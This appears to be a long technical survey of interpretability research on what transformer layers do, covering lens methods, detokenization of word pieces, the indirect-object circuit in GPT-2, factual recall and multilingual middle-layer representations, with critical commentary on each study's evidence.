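The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours updates in the opposite direction.

Belrose and colleagues measured the angle between update and gradient in Pythia-6.9B. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, as the hypothesis predicts. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, though this is far more than expected for random vectors with over eight million dimensions. Even at 0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, so nearly all of each update could serve another purpose, such as preparing information for higher layers or later positions.

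Iterative inference describes how a layer affects the prediction, while an account of distinct stages describes what operation the layer performs. Layer 2 might join two word pieces and layer 20 might raise the score of a likely next word, and both could reduce the loss. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers for tabular data, treats iterative inference as one of two non-competing hypotheses about how transformers process their input. The two kinds of account would conflict only if iterative inference meant that all layers perform the same operation. A smooth lens curve cannot show whether they do, because it tracks only the prediction. Lad and colleagues later combined such curves with other measures to mark their stages.

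Readings from successive layers can also converge on the model's output without becoming more accurate. When Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts with wrongly answered examples, readings from an early layer were 40% to 45% accurate in three models, but the final layer did no better than chance. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested models on sequences from an artificial random process with known probabilities. Tuned-lens readings from early to middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's final output was. The paper suggests that later layers may bring in expectations from ordinary text that don't suit the artificial sequences.

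### "Guess then refine"

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose that a decoder model first predicts common tokens and then refines those predictions as it processes more context. They applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B while the models continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points.

In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the first layer's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these common first-layer predictions differed from the model's final prediction, as did almost all first-layer predictions outside the thousand most frequent tokens. The other models showed the same trend.

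Gupta and colleagues reason that a layer with little information about the context does best to fall back on word frequency. The same reasoning applies to the lens, however. If a layer's vectors contained nothing useful about the next token, the output $q$ that minimizes the lens's training loss would be the average of the model's final distributions $p$:

$$\arg\min_q \, \mathbb{E}\big[D(p \,\|\, q)\big] = \mathbb{E}[p]$$

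The tuned lens would then rank the same common token first at every position, whether or not the model had made a guess. The logit lens isn't trained, so it can't learn such a default, and it gives the opposite result. Its top tokens in early layers are mostly outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failure on early layers. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves their claim about early guesses dependent on the tuned lens.

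To check for bias, they first compared the tuned lens's average probabilities for common and rare tokens with those of the final layer, and found a close match. This shows that the lens doesn't exaggerate common tokens overall, but training would produce the same match even if the vectors were uninformative. They then trained a new lens in which the token "the" counted a thousand times less towards the loss, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. This is better evidence that the weight of common tokens in training doesn't distort the results, although the check changed the weight of only one token.

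The safer conclusion from these two checks is that early vectors contain little that a linear lens can turn into a specific prediction, since neither check shows that later layers use a guess of "the" as a starting point. Specific tokens replace common ones in later layers, which shows that such information becomes available there. This fits iterative inference, but it also fits a model that prepares features for many layers before making any prediction.

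### Multiple-choice answers

Gupta and colleagues make a stronger case with multiple-choice tasks, because they also changed the models' vectors. Each prompt contained four solved examples and a new question. One task, MMLU, used exam questions with the answers A, B, C or D, and another asked whether the sentiment of a sentence was positive or negative. In the tuned-lens readings, the permitted answers rose to the top ranks within about the first half of the layers. Their order kept changing afterwards, and Pythia-6.9B on average favoured "positive" until the last layer.

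To check this without a lens, they took the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the vector at a low layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at a high layer. Up to some depth, the remaining layers can evidently still use the prompt to determine which answers are allowed, but above that depth the inserted vector determines the kind of answer the model gives.

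The layer where this switch occurred agreed with the lens's estimate in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the switch too late, partly because "neutral," which was not a permitted answer, ranked near the top in the middle layers.

The patching result shows the layer where the set of possible answers becomes fixed, but it doesn't separately test whether the model selects among them afterwards. The inserted vector carries both the set of options and the answer to the sentiment question, so the curve would look the same if the model settled both at once. Patching between two exam questions with different correct letters could separate the two steps. If the letter became fixed several layers after the set of options, that would directly support the two-phase account.

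### Facts and function words

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the average layer at which the model's final prediction first became the tuned lens's top-ranked token. Both models in the table have 32 layers, and the values are approximate.

| Token being predicted | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 20 |
| Fact with a one-token answer | 15 | 20 |
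| First token of a longer answer | 25 | 25 |

When Pythia-6.9B gave a correct three-token factual answer, such as "New York City", it reached the first, second and third tokens at about layers 27, 20 and 12. This makes sense, since "City" is easy to predict after "New York". When the models named a wrong fact, later tokens still tended to appear at earlier layers than the first. But longer answers needed more layers than one-token answers only when they were correct, so length alone does not explain the extra depth.

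Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions need fewer layers. The result for determiners supports this less strongly than it appears to in the table, because if the lens ranks "the" first by default, it will match the model's final choice at an early layer whenever that choice is "the." Comparing function words with equally common content words would help, but few content words are that common.

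Other tests of the link between difficulty and depth give mixed results. Belrose and colleagues measured how late in training Pythia-12B settled on its answer to each question and how deep in the network the tuned lens prediction settled on that answer. The two measures correlated positively on all eleven tasks, from 0.16 to 0.66. On one task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with the logit lens. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) compared right and wrong answers in five models. Wrong answers nearly always settled later on average, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3, so difficulty explains only a small part of the variation in depth.

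The result for function words concerns the word a model is about to predict, while the claim that BERT resolves parts of speech in its lower layers concerns words already in the input. Given "Toronto lost its best," Gupta and colleagues label the next word, "pitcher," as a noun and find the layer at which the model predicts it. Tenney and colleagues' probes test at which layer "best" can be identified as an adjective from its own vector. A decoder model could predict nouns late and still represent, at layer 1, the part of speech of every word it has read. The closer parallel to the function-word result is Aoyama and Schneider's work on masked words, in which BERT also predicted determiners at lower layers than proper nouns.

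### How far lens readings depend on the lens

The layer at which a computation seems to happen can shift by much of the network's depth when the lens changes. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model predicts "worst" in a sentence that begins with "best of times." The relevant steps appeared only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but from layer 3 with the tuned lens. The paper treats the earlier onset as the true one, but the tuned lens may instead have supplied a step that the model takes later, and the readings alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

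*Sparse Readout Prism* reports that two lenses can give different tokens for the same vectors when only their training text differs. The unembedding matrix may also bias the readings. In some models, the middle layers decode to English words even when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. Course notes from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University point out that a matrix trained mostly on English might turn almost any vector into English tokens.

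A lens can also miss information that affects the output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. Neither the logit lens nor a restricted tuned lens, which could rescale the vector's dimensions but not mix them, recovered the task's answers from these vectors. In the most favourable case, the tuned lens raised the share of relevant tokens only from 3.4% to 5.3%. The vectors may encode an instruction rather than an answer, though the paper says a more powerful decoder might still find the answer.

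Conversely, a readable word may have no effect on the answer. *MicroLens* (2026) used the logit lens and a newer method, the J-lens, to read a model's vectors on questions where it has to get from Dallas to Texas before it can answer. "Texas" was readable at the position of "Dallas" from layer 7, and swapping it there for another state redirected the answer 92% to 98% of the time. "Texas" was just as readable at the last token in higher layers, but swapping it there almost never changed the answer, because the model had already passed the information on.

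The J-lens showed the intermediate state at layer 7, while the logit lens showed it only at layer 22. The swaps support the J-lens's earlier reading. But the forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers compared, even after being fitted on five times as many sequences. That larger fit still used only 150 sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original work.

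## 2022–2026: joining word pieces in the first layers

Lens readings track a decoder model's next-token prediction. The early layers also have to process the tokens the model has already received, which often aren't whole words. One tokenizer splits "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian", and neither piece means much alone. A decoder model can assemble the word only at the last piece, because the position of "Libert" has no access to "arian".

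The usual account of how it does so has two steps.

1. Attention at "arian" brings in information from the position of "Libert".
2. The MLP at "arian" responds to the combination and adds a vector for the whole word to the residual stream.

A simplified MLP neuron shows how the second step can work. If $x$ is the vector for "arian", $a$ is what attention has brought from "Libert", and $w$ and $b$ are the neuron's weights and threshold, its activation is

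$$n = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + w \cdot a - b)$$

Suppose each piece contributes 1 and the threshold is 1.5. Either piece alone leaves the neuron at 0, but both together give 0.5, so the neuron fires only for the pair.

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) named this process "de-tokenization". They had made almost no progress understanding early MLP neurons in ordinary models, so they trained decoders of up to 64 layers with a different activation function, $x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$, in which strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. One early neuron in these models fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending". Three others fired on the token "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, so early layers also separated different words that share a token.

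Elhage and colleagues found the reverse process, "re-tokenization", in the last layers. One neuron fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", the next piece of "stragglers". In this account, a decoder converts tokens into words in its first layers and words back into tokens in its last, with more abstract features in between. They called this account very preliminary. The evidence came from selected neurons in models they had altered to make neurons easier to interpret, and they mostly judged a neuron by the texts that activated it most strongly.

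### Neurons for compound words

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such neurons in seven Pythia models, ordinary decoders with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compounds whose words mean something different apart, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They trained sparse probes, which could use only a few neurons at a time and sometimes just one, to distinguish each compound from word pairs that shared only its first or only its second word.

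Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired for many unrelated sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

Reading several neurons together resolves the ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons from one layer, and the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. To use invented numbers, "social security" might activate all three neurons at 2, for a total of 6, while another phrase activates only one of them, at 4, for a total of 4. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a layer represent far more features than it has neurons. It suits word pairs particularly well because only one pair can end at any given position, so two pairs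 never interfere with each other.

The weights offer indirect support. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the MLPs tended to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, as expected if they activate only when several inputs occur together. But such weights could detect many kinds of combination, and the probes show only that the neurons distinguish compounds, not that the model relies on those neurons.

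### Attention to the right piece

The neurons can respond to a pair only if attention has first brought its two parts together. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied this step in the smallest GPT-2 using its weights alone, without running the model on any text. In GPT-2, the input at position $i$ is a token embedding $e_i$ plus a learned position embedding $p_i$. After normalization by $\sigma_i$, the score that decides how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ is

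$$s_{ij} = x_i W x_j^\top + b\, x_j^\top, \qquad x_i = \frac{e_i + p_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from the head's weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, $e_i W e_j^\top / \sigma_i \sigma_j$, measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another regardless of where they stand.

They computed this term for each token against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. For "iens", the two highest-scoring partners in head 7 were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". They then used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, to test whether high scores identified pairs that are common in web text. Head 7 reached 0.88, three other heads exceeded 0.7, and four of the twelve were below 0.5.

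Of the terms that depend only on position, one rises steadily towards the current position and another oscillates. Their sum concentrates attention on the closest tokens. On real text, head 7 followed this predicted pattern, but head 1 attended mostly to the current token.

Kamoda and colleagues explain why the first layer attends to tokens that are both close and related, but not how the model avoids joining tokens that are already whole words. Head 7 doesn't seem to specialize in words split into several tokens, since for "Jackson" it favours "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

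### An inner lexicon

If a decoder assembles whole words, the vector at a word's last piece should represent the whole word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Tokens to Words*, mainly with Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They first compared 10,000 English words of two to four pieces with nonwords made by shuffling the pieces. Using the vector at the last piece, a simple classifier could hardly tell words from nonwords in the first few layers, but its accuracy reached 89% at layer 13. Using the second-to-last piece of the longer words, it reached only 61%, so telling words from nonwords depends on the word being complete.

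Next they took words that the tokenizer leaves whole and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the vector at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. At layer 15, the closest embedding belonged to the original word in more than 80% of cases. When a typo broke a word into pieces, the model still recovered the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

Words that always take several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's vector into a prompt to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer.

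They concluded that the model has an inner lexicon larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary and retrieves words from it through its MLPs. To test the role of the MLPs, they split words such as "eating" before the suffix and removed the MLP updates that pointed to the whole word. These updates occurred in only about 5% of the layers, yet retrieval fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random updates had little effect. In a second test, they split country names in two and asked the model for the capital. It answered correctly 88% of the time without any removal, 41% after the targeted removal and 74% after a random one.

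This is good evidence that the MLP updates matter. The first result is partly guaranteed by the method, because the researchers selected updates that resembled the word and then tested for that same resemblance. The capital-city result does not have this problem.

Attention changed with depth as the two-step account predicts. In 5,571 two-piece words, the second piece attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and this attention then fell by up to 90%. Whole words attended less to the token before them in the early layers, but more in later ones.

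Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a different sign of joining. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, information about the preceding tokens disappears in the early layers, but it remains when the token is a word by itself. They used this erasure to search for the model's implicit vocabulary. The highest-scoring sequences include "reticulum", "hydroxyl" and "thank you for your understanding", but also line breaks, strings of digits and snippets of code, so any lexicon they form consists of frequent strings as much as words.

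### Names and what belongs to them

The vector at the last piece of a name can also contain information related to what is named, beyond the joined pieces. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" in the 48-layer GPT-2 and in GPT-J. At each layer, they applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

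The share of related tokens rose through the layers to almost 50%, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's token embeddings. Geva and colleagues call this rise subject enrichment. Setting ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at the subject's last position reduced the share in GPT-2 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

The small effect of attention is surprising if the model must join the pieces of a name before it can add information about the subject. Perhaps a surname or other final piece is often enough for the model to retrieve related words. Enrichment overlaps with detokenization but is a different process, since it continues long after the pieces are joined and prepares for a later step in which attention extracts the particular fact needed to complete the sentence.

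### Two steps in Llama2-7B

Most of these studies test attention and MLPs separately or by correlation. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, designed an experiment to distinguish their roles. They too split whole-token words artificially, so that the intact word provides a reference. Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece of the split word and the vector of the intact word at the second-to-last layer:

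$$c = \cos\big(x^{\text{split}},\, x^{\text{whole}}\big)$$

The model behaved more normally on splits with high canonicity scores. In the top fifth of splits by canonicity, its most probable next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model continued with words like "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model continued with "raft" and "iet", apparently treating "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

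They then formed thousands of pairs, each with one successful and one failed split. In 6,409 pairs, the splits shared their last piece, as in "po-or", which succeeds, and "err-or", which fails. In 6,254 pairs, the splits shared their first piece, as in "fo-lder" and "fo-od". They inserted one component's output from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word.

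Busigin and Pinter number the layers from 0, so their layer 1 is the model's second block. When the last pieces matched, inserting the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. When the first pieces matched, the same intervention closed only 1%, because attention carried almost the same information in both runs, while inserting the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore supplies the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one.

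The patches also changed the model's predictions. The attention patch raised agreement with the most probable token for the successful word from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for the successful split itself. A patch from an unrelated word gave 3.9%.

Three attention heads accounted for most of the attention effect. Their output aligned only very weakly with the whole word's embedding, with an average cosine of 0.053. The word is therefore not yet present after attention, and the MLP still has to do most of the joining.

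Busigin and Pinter also object to the idea that the MLP looks words up in a lexicon. They multiplied the MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4 and found that canonicity rose smoothly, peaked at the normal strength, and then declined. They argue that a discrete lookup would have produced a threshold or step. That conclusion seems too strong, because they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it, and adding more or less of a retrieved vector would also change a cosine smoothly. Varying the attention signal that enters the MLP would be a better test.

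Longer words need more layers, but not in proportion to their length. Closing 80% of the gap took the layers up to layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted the vectors at all the middle positions, canonicity fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

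### Twelve models

The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested, from eight families. The number of layers it took varied with the model's position encoding. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so their match depends on the distance between tokens. ALiBi lowers the attention score in proportion to that distance. Learned absolute encoding, as in GPT-2, adds a separate trained vector for each position.

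| Position encoding | Models | Gap closed by layer 1 | Layer where 80% is closed, two pieces | Same, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, three Pythia models, Llama2-7B, Gemma-2-2B | 52–83% | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 51% | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | Two OPT models, GPT-Neo, GPT-2 Large and XL | 2–26% | 5–10 | 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter summarize the difference as 1 to 5 layers with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 with learned absolute positions. They suggest that a rotary model can attend to the previous token directly, while a model with learned positions must first identify the previous token. They have not tested this explanation, and the models differ in other ways. The closest comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share a tokenizer and training data. GPT-J reaches 80% at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5, but GPT-J is also more than four times as large.

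In the weight-based analysis, the first attention layer of the small GPT-2 already favours the right partner for "iens". Yet in the two larger GPT-2 models only 2.3% of the gap had closed by layer 1, so attending to the right piece is evidently far from enough to assemble the word.

Finally, Busigin and Pinter trained a probe to predict from an early layer whether a split would succeed. It uses a single direction, the difference between the average vectors of successful and failed splits. In Llama2-7B at layer 2, its AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. These figures are somewhat inflated because the probe only had to separate the top fifth from the bottom fifth, with the middle 60% left out.

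A more serious limit is that the study used only words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. Rare words and names that it always splits have no intact version to compare with, and joining matters most for these words.

### A stage or a local operation?

Lad and colleagues made detokenization the first of their four stages, partly because deleting the first layer is very damaging and some early heads attend to the preceding pieces of a word. Whether detokenization counts as a stage depends on where it ends, and different tests give different endpoints for Llama2-7B.

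| Test | What a high score means | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the last piece of a split word | Later layers have enough to recover the word | 2 (counted from 0) |
| Repeating a word from its vector | The vector works as a word in a new prompt | 5–7 |
| Telling words from nonwords | The two kinds of sequence lie apart | 13 |
| Finding the closest input embedding | The vector resembles the whole word's embedding | 15 |

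The patching result shows the layer by which the last position has received the necessary information, while the closest-embedding result shows a layer where the vector has taken on a particular form. So "detokenization happens at layer 1" and "detokenization happens in the early to middle layers" can both be true of the same model.

The early layers also do other work, such as distinguishing the German "die" from the Dutch "die", and a token like "the" needs no joining. Detokenization therefore seems better described as a local operation that happens mostly in the early layers than as a period in which the model does nothing else. The pattern across depth is still real, and the patching experiments support it better than probe scores alone could.

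Names and idioms are harder to classify. Head 7 in GPT-2 treats "Michael Jackson" much like "sapiens", and Gurnee and colleagues' compounds consist entirely of whole words. But Busigin and Pinter found that the attention patch at layer 1 closed only 6.2% of the gap for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Those pairs have no joint meaning, so the comparison doesn't show whether names behave more like split words or ordinary pairs. Running the same patch on names that share a surname would help to settle this.

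It is unclear whether BERT's early layers also join word pieces, because the experiments on joining all used decoder models. BERT does receive word pieces, and Jawahar and colleagues found that its vectors for short phrases grouped by phrase type best at layer 1. Kamoda and colleagues cite evidence that RoBERTa, an encoder closely related to BERT, also learns to favour nearby tokens. But an encoder could assemble a word at any or all of its pieces. BERT also uses learned absolute positions, so if Busigin and Pinter's explanation is right and carries over to encoders, joining could take 5 to 10 of BERT-base's 12 layers.

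In the Pythia family, joining takes the same number of layers however deep the model is. The three models have 16, 24 and 32 layers, and all reached the 80% mark at layer 3 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for four-piece words. By contrast, Tenney and colleagues found that the pipeline tasks took more layers in deeper BERT models.

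## 2022–2026: building features in the middle layers

After a decoder model has assembled a name from its pieces, it must still compute how the name affects the next word. Several groups of researchers argue that this happens largely in the middle layers, which build features that later layers use but that do not yet show in the prediction. A feature here is any property that a vector encodes, such as "this name has occurred before" or "this city is in Europe". In the most detailed example, researchers traced the intermediate steps head by head for one type of sentence in a small model.

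### Choosing between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. On sentences built from 15 templates, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the model, possibly because it counts any word other than the right name as an error.

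Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find the heads responsible. They took a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, none repeated, so neither of the first two was the obvious answer. They replaced one head's output with its output from that second sentence, but only along the direct route to a chosen later component. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell, the connection mattered.

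Working backwards from the output, they found three steps. (They number the layers from 0. The numbers here count the first block as layer 1.)

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads in layers 1 and 4 attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads in layers 6 and 7 produce the same signal by a detour. Heads in layers 3 and 5 copy "John" to the position after it, "went", and the induction heads find "went" by matching this copy with the second "John".
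2. At "to", the last position, S-inhibition heads in layers 8 and 9 attend mostly to the second "John" and bring over the signal (S stands for subject).
3. Also at "to", name mover heads in layers 10 and 11 attend to the earlier names. The signal steers them away from "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The signal in step 2 is mostly a pointer to a place in the sentence. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences, which changed the position that the signal indicated, the name, or both. The resulting logit difference was approximately

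$$\Delta \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and $T$ is 1 for the original name, −1 for the other name and 0 for an unrelated one. With only the position swapped, the formula gives −1.32 (they measured −0.99), and GPT-2 prefers "John". With only the name swapped, it gives 1.32 (they measured 1.77), and "Mary" still wins.

This is a clear case of a feature that the model must compute before it can predict the next word. The feature encodes that the name at this position is a repeat, which is not itself a candidate for the next word. The heads that most directly raise the logit of "Mary" appear only in layers 10 and 11.

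The circuit has 26 heads, including two that lower the correct name's logit and eight backup name movers. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backups took over. When they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But they also searched for weak points and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 logits, so the account is incomplete.

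The circuit also explains only which name GPT-2 produces, not why it produces a name at all. The averages came from sentences with the same template, so they still indicated that a name should come next. The circuit doesn't explain what the MLPs do either, although GPT-2 preferred the wrong name when Wang and colleagues disabled all of them above the first layer.

### Coreference without a coreference label

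In the classical pipeline, a coreference system would mark the two occurrences of "John" as the same person. A later step would use semantic roles to infer that John is the giver and Mary the likely recipient. GPT-2's circuit predicts "Mary" without either step. It detects that a token has occurred before and avoids that token's earlier position. The duplicate token heads also attend to repeats in sequences of random tokens, which contain no coreference.

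Wang and colleagues exploited this shortcut by adding a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the clause where John gives something away. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary sentences and 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. A system that tracked who gave what to whom would not be expected to respond so differently to the two additions.

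A coreference probe like the one Tenney and colleagues used might still do well here. It would receive the vectors for both occurrences of "John", and the second vector contains a pointer to the first occurrence. The probe could turn that pointer into the label "same person". The circuit doesn't need this label, though, and it would have no repeated name to match if the second clause began with "he". A high score would therefore show that the model has information relevant to coreference, but not that it resolves coreference in general.

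### From a subject to a fact

Factual recall follows a similar order. When a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", the early MLPs first add related information at "Music", which Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment. To see how the right fact then reaches the last position, they blocked attention from "by" to selected earlier positions, across nine consecutive layers at a time in the 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 sentences that it had completed correctly.

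Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle to upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, at lower layers. The last position apparently receives information about the relation before information about the subject. This order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

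Geva and colleagues then applied the unembedding to what each layer's attention added at the last position. In 68.2% of the sentences, the top token in at least one layer was the model's final answer. That share fell to 30.2% without attention to the subject. The same test on MLP outputs found the final answer in 31.3% of the sentences, so attention does most of the answer extraction.

Attention does more than copy a finished answer. When Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the subject's vector at the moment of extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2, the weights of at least one attention head were enough to link the subject to the answer, and most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45. The enriched subject vector is therefore another example of preparation that decoding the next word would largely miss.

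### Places and dates

Enrichment seems to include specific knowledge. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures and artworks, along with news headlines, through Llama 2 and Pythia models. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the last token's vector. The probes' predictions improved smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

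The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probes explained on new names, at 60% of the models' depth.

| What the probe predicts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
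| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Asking the model for the location or date before giving the name made almost no difference. This makes sense for a decoder, which has to prepare a name for whatever might follow. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores, so context does affect the process.

A probe might get these scores even if the model had no map. If the vectors encoded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training data and put every place at the centre of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing gives 0.5. For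 Llama-2-70B, leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put unseen countries in roughly the right direction but not at the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space, and accept that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result. For historical figures, leaving out a century hardly changed the error (0.115 to 0.119).

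"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also reports single neurons that respond to place or date, and describes their existence as very strong evidence that the model uses these features. That seems too strong, because a neuron can correlate with a date without affecting the output. A more convincing experiment fixed one such neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values while the model processed prompts ending in "was written in 19" for a well-known song, film and book. This changed the predicted decade in all three cases.

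### Three phases in multilingual prompts

These studies look at what a vector encodes about a name. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, asked instead when a word's meaning becomes visible in the prediction. They gave Llama 2 prompts with one obvious next word, for example four French words with their Chinese translations followed by "fleur" ("flower"), and applied the logit lens at every layer. For translation into Chinese, the 80-layer model went through three phases:

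| Layers | Entropy of the lens prediction | Most probable version of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 | Neither language |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

The vectors in the second phase might simply be English words waiting for translation. Wendler and colleagues argue against this with a measure they call token energy, which compares a vector $h$ with the unembedding vectors $u_t$ of all the tokens:

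$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t \, \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t} \, \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

A typical output token would score about 100%, but the vectors stayed near 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of each vector therefore points in directions with little effect on the immediate prediction. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space" shared between languages. They suggest that this space lies closer to English tokens because almost 90% of the training data was English.

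Low token energy leaves room for the middle layers to represent concepts, but does not show that they do. Wendler and colleagues say they understand little about the structure of this space. The English readings also come from the logit lens, and could result from its bias towards English tokens. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final output, which is Chinese, and so would hide any English step.

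Patching avoids this problem. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) inserted vectors from one translation prompt into another in Llama-2-7B and concluded that the model settles the output language first and the concept second. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) explains that such a test shows languages share a space only if the inserted vector is an average over several languages and the model then expresses its concept in a language that was not among them. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which vectors for different languages became more similar until about three quarters of the way through the layers and then less similar, which fits a shared space without relying on a lens.

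"Language first" is compatible with the three phases, where Chinese appears last, because a model can encode early that the answer should be in Chinese and use this information only when it selects a token. Encoding the language first would match the order in factual recall, where information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. All of this evidence comes from simple prompts, most of them about single words, so it reveals little about how Llama 2 processes a Chinese paragraph.

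### A peak in dimension

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, looked for a middle phase in ordinary text, without labels or a lens. They measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways a set of vectors varies. For example, a curved sheet of paper in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

Their estimate relies on distances between neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance to a point's $k$-th nearest neighbour, then

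$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}$$

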